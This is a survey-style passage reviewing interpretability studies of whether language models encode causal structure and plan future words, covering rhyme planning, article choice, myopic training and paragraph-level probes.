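The method is hard to apply to ordinary language, because nobody can say what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. It also wouldn't settle whether hidden states carry causal structure that the answers don't show. The obvious altered world is one where every cause and effect are reversed, but this only swaps the probe's two labels, and a linear classifier can learn either labeling equally well.

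### Finding and changing a causal arrow

The robot experiment looked for the variables of a causal process. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, looked for the arrows. They wrote text in an artificial language about systems of four variables, in which

Vⱼ = wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ + noise, for all i < j

Each weight is −1, 0 or 1. If w₁₂ is 1, raising V₁ by one raises V₂ by one, and if w₁₂ is 0, there is no arrow from V₁ to V₂. The six possible arrows and four constants give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems, each with a four-letter name.

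Some lines of text reported noisy measurements of a system, often after someone had set one or two of its variables. Others answered counterfactual questions about the system. For 1,000 of the systems, a 12-layer transformer was given only the measurements, but it answered counterfactual questions about them with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average. It must have inferred each system from the measurements and then applied a procedure it had learned from other systems.

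Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained linear probes to read the weights of a system's six arrows from the hidden state at the last letter of its name. The names are arbitrary, so the probes can't infer the weights from the wording. The probes were at chance, about 33 percent, on the first layer's output, and reached 65 to 77 percent accuracy for the six arrows in their best layers. The transformer's answers were almost perfect, so it must store much of each system elsewhere or in a form that these probes can't read.

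They then changed the hidden state until the probe read w₁₂ as 1 instead of 0. In the example they show, the transformer's answers changed to match the system with the new arrow. They made the change at layer 3, where the probe for this arrow was only about 40 percent accurate, so it would be useful to know how often the edit works. Still, the example is direct evidence that a network trained to predict text can represent a causal arrow and use it. The training was unusually favourable, with about 3,000 sets of measurements for each system.

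### Causal graphs from ordinary language models

Nobody knows the true causal graph for an ordinary language model. Several studies try to recover a graph from the model's activations, but it isn't always clear what that graph describes.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, built a graph whose nodes are the tokens of one text. They calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly two tokens' representations are related after accounting for the other tokens, and fed these into a standard causal discovery algorithm. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, extended the approach to GPT models. Each input sequence gets its own graph, so its arrows describe how the tokens in that sequence depend on each other. The word "barometer" may help predict the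 word "storm" even though barometers don't cause storms.

Such a graph can describe the world when the inputs are measurements of it. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* trained transformers to predict several quantities over time, and recovered the causal graph from how sensitive each prediction was to each past value. The paper proves that this method works under certain conditions. In ordinary text, the inputs are words rather than measurements, and people often mention an effect before its cause.

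Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, used features instead of tokens. They assume that each hidden state is a linear mixture of features, and that each feature zᵢ at token t follows

zᵢ(t) = Σ Bᵢⱼ zⱼ(t − 1) + Σ Mᵢⱼ zⱼ(t) + noise

B contains the arrows from the previous token's features, and M contains the arrows between features at the same token. They prove that the features and arrows can be recovered, except for the features' order and scale, if there are few arrows, the arrows within a token never form a loop, the features vary enough, and connected features have different causes at the previous token. They acknowledge that language models aren't linear and use linearity as an approximation.

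Even if the assumptions hold, the arrows can't be causal links inside the network. All the features come from one layer, and when a transformer reads a fixed text, changing one feature in the output of layer 12 can affect layer 13 but not the other features in layer 12's output. The fitted arrows therefore summarise which features tend to accompany or follow each other.

*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) has the same problem. It fits graphs to 64 features from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and reports that removing the features with the most outgoing arrows had 5.65 times the effect of removing random ones. But the features were removed from the fitted equations, not from GPT-2. If a feature has the value 2 and its arrow to another has the weight 0.3, the equations predict that removing the first will change the second by 0.6,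 whatever GPT-2 would do. Features with many arrows naturally have larger effects in the equations than random ones, which often have no arrows. The result therefore provides no evidence about how GPT-2 works.

Chen, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, compared the causal graphs their method found in six language models with the graph they expected by common sense. They gave the models news reports, fairy tales and plain stories, each with a background, a condition and an ending. They expected the background to affect the condition, and both to affect the ending. The method assumes that all three styles share one linear causal graph whose arrows differ in strength between styles, and it uses those differences to find the arrows. It found 15 of the 18 expected arrows across the six models, and the complete graph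 in three of them.

The expected graph contains every arrow that three ordered variables can have, so the test can't show whether the method leaves out arrows that shouldn't be there. The arrows also follow the order of the parts in a story, so the graph may reflect how people tell stories. Chen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They suggest testing such methods by changing a recovered feature and checking whether the observed data change as the graph predicts. For a language model, this could mean altering its representation of a story's background and checking whether it writes a different ending.

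## Do models choose a rhyme or a noun before writing the words that lead to it?

When a model plans, a word it hasn't written yet seems to influence the words before it. The influence has to come from an early representation of the later word, which researchers can look for and alter. Rhyming couplets are a good test case because we know roughly which word the second line must end with.

### The carrot and the rabbit

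Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to lead to it.

Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation. They traced the causes of the word "rabbit" with the same kind of attribution graph they had used for the capital of Texas, and found that an important part of the computation took place at the newline, the token that marks the end of the first line. Simplified, the graph was

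"it" → rhymes with "it" → rabbit, habit → say "rabbit"

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line.

To test the graph, they suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. They intervened at one token at a time, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere unsurprisingly did little. But adding "green" could have changed the last word from any position.

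The middle of the line changed too. The "rabbit" features contributed to the word "like" through features for comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model switched to wording that suited "habit". In another poem, adding "green" changed the second line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The researchers then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word in 70 percent of cases. If every poem received both features, this is 35 lines out of 50, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 56 to 81 percent. One published line ended in "hare" after they added the "rabbit" feature, so it may represent the animal as well as the word.

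This experiment shows that the newline can control the ending, but not how often it does so without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. The test of different positions used a single poem.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions also show a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". Such a description is weaker evidence than an intervention, because the hidden state may contain only the first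 line, and the model that writes the description could infer a likely rhyme from that line.

### Two conditions for planning

The couplet lets us state the distinction that Hanna and Ameisen draw between forward and backward planning more exactly. If r is the representation of "rabbit" at the newline, forward planning requires

P(rabbit | r intact) > P(rabbit | r erased)

and backward planning requires

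P(rabbit | middle written with r) > P(rabbit | middle written without r)

In the second comparison, only the middle of the line may differ. It isn't enough for r to change the middle, because the new words might lead to "rabbit" equally well. For example, erasing r might turn "His hunger was like a starving" into "His hunger was like an eager".

### Steering 23 open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the rabbit experiment on Claude, so in 2026 several groups looked for planning in open models. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, more than any of the other groups. They had Claude write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light". They used 85 of each family's lines to compute mean-difference steering vectors, which they applied with a strength of 1.5, and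 kept the other 20 for testing.

They added a vector at a single token of the first line and sampled 50 second lines for each test line. In one example, the first line described a house built of brick, and Gemma2 9B wrote that the house stood for years, "enduring every trick". When steered towards the "-ain" rhyme family, it tended to write "enduring sun and rain".

Steering toward a new rhyme at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In all but the models that rhymed worst, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

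However, the model could produce this result without planning. Steering at "brick" towards "-ain" may make the model process the line as if it had ended in "pain". It would then end the next line in "rain" even if it chose the rhyme only at the last word, based on the first line. Changing "brick" to "pain" in the prompt would have the same effect, and that wouldn't be evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen-3 models do look back in this way. They examined up to 100 rhyming couplets per model. In the larger models, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active partway through the second line. Attention then retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen strongly suppressed the line-end features, models above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed less than 20 percent of the couplets they had previously rhymed. When they activated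 the features too early, the rhyme came more than two words early.

The newline is a better place to test for a plan because it has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

### Is the rhyme at the newline?

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They used activation patching, which has the advantage that the inserted hidden state is one the model produced itself. For example, they took the state from a first line ending in "fear" and inserted it into a run on the same line ending in "fright". If the second line then rhymed with "fear", the patch had succeeded. They used five such pairs and 20 samples for each. When they replaced the states at every layer, the success rates for the largest models and for Gemma-3-12B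 were:

| Model | Last word patched (%) | Newline patched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 (83 to 94) | 0 (0 to 4) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 (77 to 91) | 67 (57 to 75) |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 (67 to 83) | 1 (0 to 5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 (66 to 82) | 2 (1 to 7) |

The 95 percent intervals in brackets are too narrow because they were calculated as if the 100 samples were independent, when the samples come from only five pairs. For patches at a single layer, Ma and Rui calculated intervals that allow for this. The best newline patch in Gemma-3-27B, at layer 33, succeeded in 63 percent of samples, with an interval of 48 to 78 percent. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent.

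In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stops changing the rhyme around layer 30, just as patching the newline starts to change it. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, because information about the rhyme seems to move from one token to the other. They traced it to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They patched only the last word, recorded what these heads wrote to the newline, and inserted that output into an ordinary run. This changed the rhyme in 57 percent of samples, nearly as often as replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads never changed the rhyme.

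They also trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, and tested them on 200 others. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline predicted this word clearly better than a probe at the first word of the second line. Probes could therefore predict the rhyme from the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though patching the newline had almost no effect on what these models wrote. A study that used only probes would have concluded that all three models had a plan.

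Size alone doesn't explain which models use the newline. Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use it, whereas the much smaller Gemma2 9B does, according to Maar and colleagues. Tokenization doesn't explain it either, because Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B split text into tokens identically but differ in whether they use the newline. Ma and Rui leave open why some models use it and others don't.

### A correction for two small models

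*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported a planning site like Claude's in two very small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, Jacopin gave Gemma a four-line poem with the last word missing, suppressed features for words like "about" and "out", and added a feature for "around". These changes raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only when made at one position in the poem.

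That position was the last token of the prompt, directly before the missing word. Adding a feature that promotes "around" there will make "around" more likely whether or not the model plans. In July 2026, Jacopin published a correction acknowledging that Anthropic's planning site was the newline and that the newline had no causal effect on the rhyme in these two models.

A follow-up, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), made it easier for an intervention at the newline to have an effect. The prompts now stopped at the end of the third line, so the models had to write the whole fourth line. Jacopin sampled 8,640 lines across four combinations of model and transcoder. With one of the two transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, adding "around" at the newline and suppressing the natural rhyme made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about",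 which still ends with the original rhyme.

The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of these lines ended by repeating the added word. Without them, the numbers were 17 and 23, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.42).

This still isn't a fair test of the claim about Claude. Jacopin looked for features that directly promote a given word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced its causes. Features chosen by Jacopin's method will tend to produce their word immediately, so the search could have missed other features that store a plan.

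Patching avoids this problem because it doesn't involve choosing features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and copied the newline's hidden states from one to the other at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The fourth line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching (p = 0.12). The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4 percent. The result is strong evidence that this model doesn't store a usable rhyme at the newline. However, the model produced the natural rhyme in only 28 percent of lines, so the experiment gave it few opportunities to show planning.

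An earlier study, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), reported similar evidence. Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the final token, so the study's working hypothesis was that the model improvised the rhyme.

Jacopin describes the new results as a boundary condition on Anthropic's finding, not a refutation. The results don't rule out planning elsewhere in the line. A model could keep information about the rhyme at the end of the previous line, where it first read it, and choose the next line's final word halfway through that line.

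### A planned word or a remembered sound?

Even if a newline controls the rhyme, it might hold only a record of what the model has read. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B copy information from the last word of the first line, and that information may be only the word's sound. The model could store that sound without having chosen how the next line will end.

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have gone further than this, because the features at its newline represented particular words that weren't in the prompt. Maar and colleagues tested for this in Gemma by steering at the newline towards either "light" or "night". Because these words rhyme, the steering vector had to target a particular word and not just a sound. Steering changed a word's probability by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between rhyme families. They tested only one prompt, with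 500 samples for each estimate, but the result suggests that these models mainly choose a sound at the newline, and that the larger one may also favour a particular word.

Some evidence suggests that the newline carries the rhyme sound for use in the next line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the newline after a first line with that rhyme, but not at the newline after the second line, when the couplet is complete and the rhyme is no longer needed. If the newline merely accumulated information about the preceding words, the feature should be active at both newlines. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not especially active at either newline, which is consistent with newline steering failing in that model.

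But Gemma3 27B doesn't depend on the newline alone. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the newline, the model could still get the rhyme from the last word before it. The model could also rhyme when they blocked only that word, but blocking both severely damaged its rhyming.

### Do the middle words prepare for the rhyme?

A remembered sound counts as a plan if it helps determine the words that lead up to the rhyme. Maar et al. and Hanna and Ameisen tested for this using different methods and got different results.

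Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test. They removed the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply a new last word. From the couplet about the brick house, the model would see only

And stood for years, enduring every ...

If the model writes "trick", or another word with the same rhyme, when it no longer has access to "brick", the middle of the line must make that rhyme more likely. All the models produced words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme to a similar degree.

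This is evidence that the middle of the line contains clues to the rhyme, but the clues may not come from planning. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be about darkness, and so is the second line, which may then end in "light" because of its subject. Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same, but a vector made from lines ending in "night" and "light" may encode the subject as well as the sound. Chance here means how often the other rhyme families turn up. A better baseline would use second lines that a model wrote on the same subject without having to rhyme.

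In a context-swap test on 985 first lines of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of each line and strengthened those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-3 then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The largest version rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time without any intervention. The result counts as forward planning by their definition, though one could object that the intervention changed what the model had read.

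They then took two versions of the second line, one written normally and one under steering, cut off the last word of each, and had the model complete both with steering on. If the steered words had set up the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after them than after the original words. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both.

Hanna and Ameisen also had the model complete both versions with steering off. It produced the original rhyme almost 60 percent of the time after the steered words and almost 100 percent of the time after the original words. The second score was nearly guaranteed because they had kept only couplets in which the model had rhymed successfully, so the difference is not strong evidence that the original words prepared for the original rhyme.

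The steered words differed from the original ones. In the two larger models, steering changed the line earlier than random sampling did. The rhyme features therefore influence the middle of the line, but mostly without making the new rhyme easier to reach.

The context-swap test may underestimate backward planning. Steering produced the new rhyme in fewer than half of the cases, so the model may not have been planning for that rhyme in many of the steered lines, and averaging over them would hide an effect in the rest. The regeneration test can overestimate backward planning, because it can count a shared subject as preparation for a rhyme.

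The two results are also compatible if models prepare only the last few words. In "enduring sun and rain", "sun and" is enough to make "rain" likely, and the model might have chosen "rain" just before writing those two words. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that act a few words ahead. For example, a feature for saying "night" was active in Qwen-3 14B before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features in the middle of children's stories, the models sometimes wrote whole phrases that fit the word, such as "in the night" or "a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but only a small minority of couplets involved these features.

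### Why the couplet studies disagree

| Study | Models | Intervention | Where it changed the rhyme | Evidence that the middle prepares for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing and adding features | Newline | Clear in the published examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering with average differences | Last word in all, newline mainly in two | Positive regeneration test |
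| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Suppressing and adding rhyme features | End of the first line, in the larger models | Mostly negative context-swap test |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Patching | Last word in most, newline in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Adding features, patching | Directly before the rhyme | Not tested |

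Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui report similar results but draw different conclusions. Both found that changing the last word of the first line changes the rhyme in most models, and that the newline matters in few. Maar and colleagues count an effect at either position as forward planning, so they find it everywhere. Ma and Rui call a position a "planning site" only if its hidden state can redirect the rhyme, and they focus on whether that site moves to the newline, which they find in one model.

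Differences between models explain some of the remaining disagreement. The very small models that Jacopin tested rhyme badly, so their failure is weak evidence about Claude. But model differences can't explain the disagreement about backward planning, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models. That disagreement probably comes from differences in the tests and steering methods.

The evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku remains the strongest, because the interventions changed both a particular word and the structure of the line leading up to it. It is also the hardest to check, because, as Jacopin points out, Lindsey and colleagues didn't publish the strength of their interventions or the probabilities without them, and nobody else has access to the model or the transcoder.

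### Choosing "a" or "an"

English articles allow a simpler test, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Maar and colleagues asked questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale", using 20 nouns. When they steered the models at the end of a question towards a noun that takes the other article, all 23 models shifted towards that article. But the steering vectors came from questions about elephants or about whales. Adding one may have changed which animal the model treated as the subject of the question, just as steering at "brick" may change which word it treats as the one it read.

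Hanna and Ameisen intervened on the representation of the answer itself. They gave Qwen-3 models 458 prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The word "accountant" isn't in the prompt, so any representation of it must come from the model. "An" was correct for 105 of the prompts. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of those 105 cases, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

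They then looked for transcoder features that were active at "is" and represented the coming noun. The graph for this example, simplified, was

financial records → accountant → say "an"

Setting the noun's features to zero lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying them by five, on prompts that a model had got wrong, raised it. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often got the article wrong. Multiplying random features by five didn't help. Where "a" was correct, neither zeroing nor multiplying the noun's features had much effect, presumably because the models default to "a" unless something raises the probability of "an".

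The word "accountant" often follows "an", so the model's "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, without any mechanism for choosing articles. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features, including those for saying "a" or "an".

A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word and write "an" as the start of it. This explanation is less plausible for another of their tasks, where the model continues a text such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The correct verb is "is", because one dog remains, and "is 1" isn't a familiar phrase. Models with at least 8 billion parameters chose the right verb every time. In these models too, features for the number promoted the verb, and suppressing them made "is" less likely.

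Smaller models sometimes wrote "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb, but they didn't use the result in time to choose the verb. So a model can produce the later word without preparing for it.

Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma3 27B, asking how many of seven keys were left after someone lost four. Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93 percent of samples and "1" in 58 percent. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the change in verb alone didn't cause the change in number. But steering had an unusually strong effect on this prompt. On average, it changed the number in no more than 9 percent of cases.

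The ability doesn't automatically extend to similar tasks. Hanna and Ameisen also tested 411 Spanish nouns, which need either "el" or "la". Even the largest model chose "la" in no more than 60 percent of the cases that needed it, and few features for the upcoming noun were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with cases that are common and matter most for predicting text.

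They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage more planning. Suppose a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an accountant". It receives a small penalty for the article, but the training text then supplies the correct "an", so predicting "accountant" is no harder than if the model had planned. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own writing has to continue from "a", so this kind of training may encourage more planning.

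## How far ahead do hidden states look in ordinary text?

Researchers know which later word to look for in a rhyming couplet but seldom do in ordinary text, so most studies of ordinary text start by measuring how much of the upcoming text can be decoded from a hidden state.

In an early attempt, *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the tokens after the next one from single hidden states in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", so the hidden state at "in" might already contain "York". They tried linear readouts, and also copied the hidden state to the end of an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. The best version used a prompt made of ten vectors trained for this purpose. It predicted the right token two places ahead more than 48 percent of the time, compared with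 20 percent for a baseline built from counts of token pairs.

This overstates what the single hidden state contains. According to the paper's formulas, the second run also receives the tokens in between, so the model is given "New" and only has to predict "York". Linear readouts, which used only the hidden state, were right about 25 percent of the time at the layer where the trained prompt worked best. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The trained prompt was right 26 percent of the time when the model was least confident about its next token, and 95 percent of the time when it was most confident.

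### Prepared for later, or useful now?

If a hidden state used to predict "New" contains "York", the model may not have put it there for later use, because representing New York City is also the best way to predict "New". *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something for use at later tokens even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps most with the next token happens to help with later ones too.

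Ordinary training can produce pre-caching even though it scores each prediction separately. Later positions read earlier hidden states through attention, so an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. If gᵢⱼ is the adjustment that the error at position j makes to the computation at position i, then

ordinary update = Σ gᵢⱼ, for all j ≥ i

myopic update = Σ gᵢᵢ

Myopic training adjusts the computation at each position only to reduce the error in that position's own prediction. The resulting model can still read earlier hidden states, but it has not been trained to prepare them for later use. Wu and colleagues call the difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training the myopia gap, and use it to measure how much pre-caching helps.

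They first built a task that rewards preparation. Each position n receives a random number xₙ and a switch. The target is

yₙ = xₙ, if the switch is off

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), if it is on

The efficient method is to compute sin(10xₙ) at position n, where it is useless, and let later positions add up the stored values. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this. A linear probe could read sin(10xₙ) after the first layer, and the probe couldn't have computed the sine itself, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) are almost uncorrelated. In one version the switch was on only 1 percent of the time, so about 90 percent of the sines were never needed, but the transformer computed them anyway. Across all versions, the ordinary transformers had errors between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic transformers had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering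 zero.

On language, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Next token only, with earlier hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so about 94 percent of the benefit of context is available without pre-caching. The third row shows that the ordinary model loses very little accuracy on the present token for the sake of later ones.

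The myopia gap grew with model size across Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already been trained in the ordinary way, so some of their gap may come from having to unlearn that training. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for preparation over longer distances.

Neither explanation is the same as planning. A transformer that stores sines doesn't represent a later output. When a model represents "accountant" in order to choose "an", the representation helps predict the next token, so it counts as a breadcrumb, and myopic training could reward it just as well. A small myopia gap is therefore evidence that a model does little to prepare information for later tokens when doing so would worsen its next-token prediction, but it isn't evidence against backward planning.

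### Predicting a response from its prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tried to predict properties of a whole response before the model had written any of it. They trained small nonlinear probes on the hidden states of the prompt in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and in the base models behind them. The probes had to predict

- the length of the response and the number of steps in a mathematical solution
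- which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a statement accurately

The probes for length and number of steps gave predictions that correlated with the true values, and the others beat random guessing. The probes also worked, though less accurately, on prompts from a different dataset. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were much less accurate than the probe. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan their responses, but leave open whether the representations influence what the models write.

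But the prompt also gives information about the response. A request for an essay will get a longer answer than a request for a date, and a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to introduce a frog. A probe that has learned such regularities will beat random guessing even if the model hasn't planned its response, just as the later output of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable without any planning. Dong and colleagues argue that the probes rely on more than simple correlations, because many of the properties are hard to read in early layers. This shows that the network has to process the prompt first, but working out that a story takes place beside a pond also requires processing.

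Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals. A probe on the prompt's last token predicted the animal fairly well in some models, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer of Llama-3-8B. They then copied the last token's hidden states, at every layer, from a prompt that had led to one animal into the run on a prompt that had led to another.

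If those states contained the model's choice, the story should have switched to the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases in every model. Fewer than 30 percent of the stories changed animal at all.

The choice could still exist at other positions in the prompt, which the patch did not change. The patch also had a stronger effect on Llama-3-8B, the only model that both studies tested, than on the other models. The stories are another reason to doubt that the model planned ahead. One introduces "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit a squirrel or a kitten equally well, so even if the model had chosen the fox early, it did not use them to prepare for it.

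### The next paragraph

Paragraph breaks are a natural place to look for a plan, because the model has finished one topic and must start another. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of recovering the next paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states at the break. One copies the states at every layer into an otherwise blank prompt and lets the model write. The other uses a linear map to convert the states into a vector that a separate network decodes into text.

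They measured how similar the recovered paragraph was to the one the model had written, using vectors that represent the meaning of each text:

| Information available | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Hidden states copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Hidden states through the linear map | 0.55 |
| The whole preceding text | 0.82 |

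The hidden states at the break are thus about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. They contain the subject much more reliably than the details. The linear map produced text in the same field as the original or a related one 76 percent of the time, but matched the original's details in moderate depth only 3 percent of the time. For copied states, these figures were 43 and 15 percent.

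The baseline with no information makes these results look better than they are. The prompt gave the document's subject, so a state that contained only information about that subject would often produce a paragraph in the right field. Comparing the recovered text with other paragraphs of the same document would show how much of it is specific to the next paragraph.

Pochinkov and colleagues also looked for an outline of the whole document in the hidden states at the end of the prompt. Using a linear map, they recovered a subject at least moderately similar to the document's in 54 percent of cases, but details that matched even minimally in only 24 percent.

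To find out when the hidden states begin to encode the next topic, they had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. They then copied the states at each token near the paragraph break into a blank prompt and compared the resulting text with the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 for states from before the break, 0.48 for those at the break and 0.65 for those after it. They conclude that the model is rather myopic and plans a paragraph only when it reaches it.

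But the test would probably miss an earlier plan. If we copy a state from the middle of the blockchain paragraph, the model will continue that paragraph, even if the state also contains information about Mayan architecture. The success at the break is equally ambiguous. The model needs the new topic there just to write the next word, so the topic could be what Wu and colleagues call a breadcrumb.

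### Measuring the horizon without a probe

A flexible probe may do part of the work itself, so Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided training one to predict future text. They trained an auxiliary network to compress a large block of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes, for example 256, from which it had to reconstruct the block as well as possible. They did the same for the final hidden state at each later token. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

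I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here a is the code for the hidden states of the prompt and b is the code for a later state. Suppose each has two equally common values. The mutual information is log 2, or one bit, if a determines b, and zero if they are independent. Compression discards a lot of information, so the absolute values mean little, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare only values from the same experiment.

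They applied the method to small transformers trained on two artificial tasks. In the first, the models continued strings generated by an invented grammar. The prompt's hidden states contained the most information about the next token, and only about a fifth as much about the token ten places later.

The second task was to find a path through a network of numbered points, always from point 1 to point 2. A simplified prompt is

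4 3, 7 2, 1 5, 9 4, 5 7, 1 9 :

Each pair is a connection, and the answer is 1 5 7 2. From point 1 the model can go to 5 or 9, but the route through 9 ends at 3, so the model has to look further ahead to tell which is right. On short paths like this one, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate point (7) than about the first (5), so the information did not decay steadily in this task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might. Here, 7 is easy to find because it is the only point connected to 2.

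How far ahead hidden states look therefore depends on what the task requires. It is still unclear how far ahead they look in ordinary prose, because the researchers used web text only for a different measurement. In that measurement, the most recent tokens and the last layers carried the most information about the model's next choice.

They also tested whether a model represents correct answers that it doesn't give. Each path problem had two correct routes, with no intermediate points in common, and at least one decoy that missed the goal. For problems the model solved, they divided the information that its hidden states contained about the unused correct route by the information about a decoy:

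| Paths | Training | Ratio | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | One token ahead | 7.60 | 92 |
| Short | Several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88 |
| Long | One token ahead | 1.45 | 60 |
| Long | Several tokens ahead | 1.82 | 85 |

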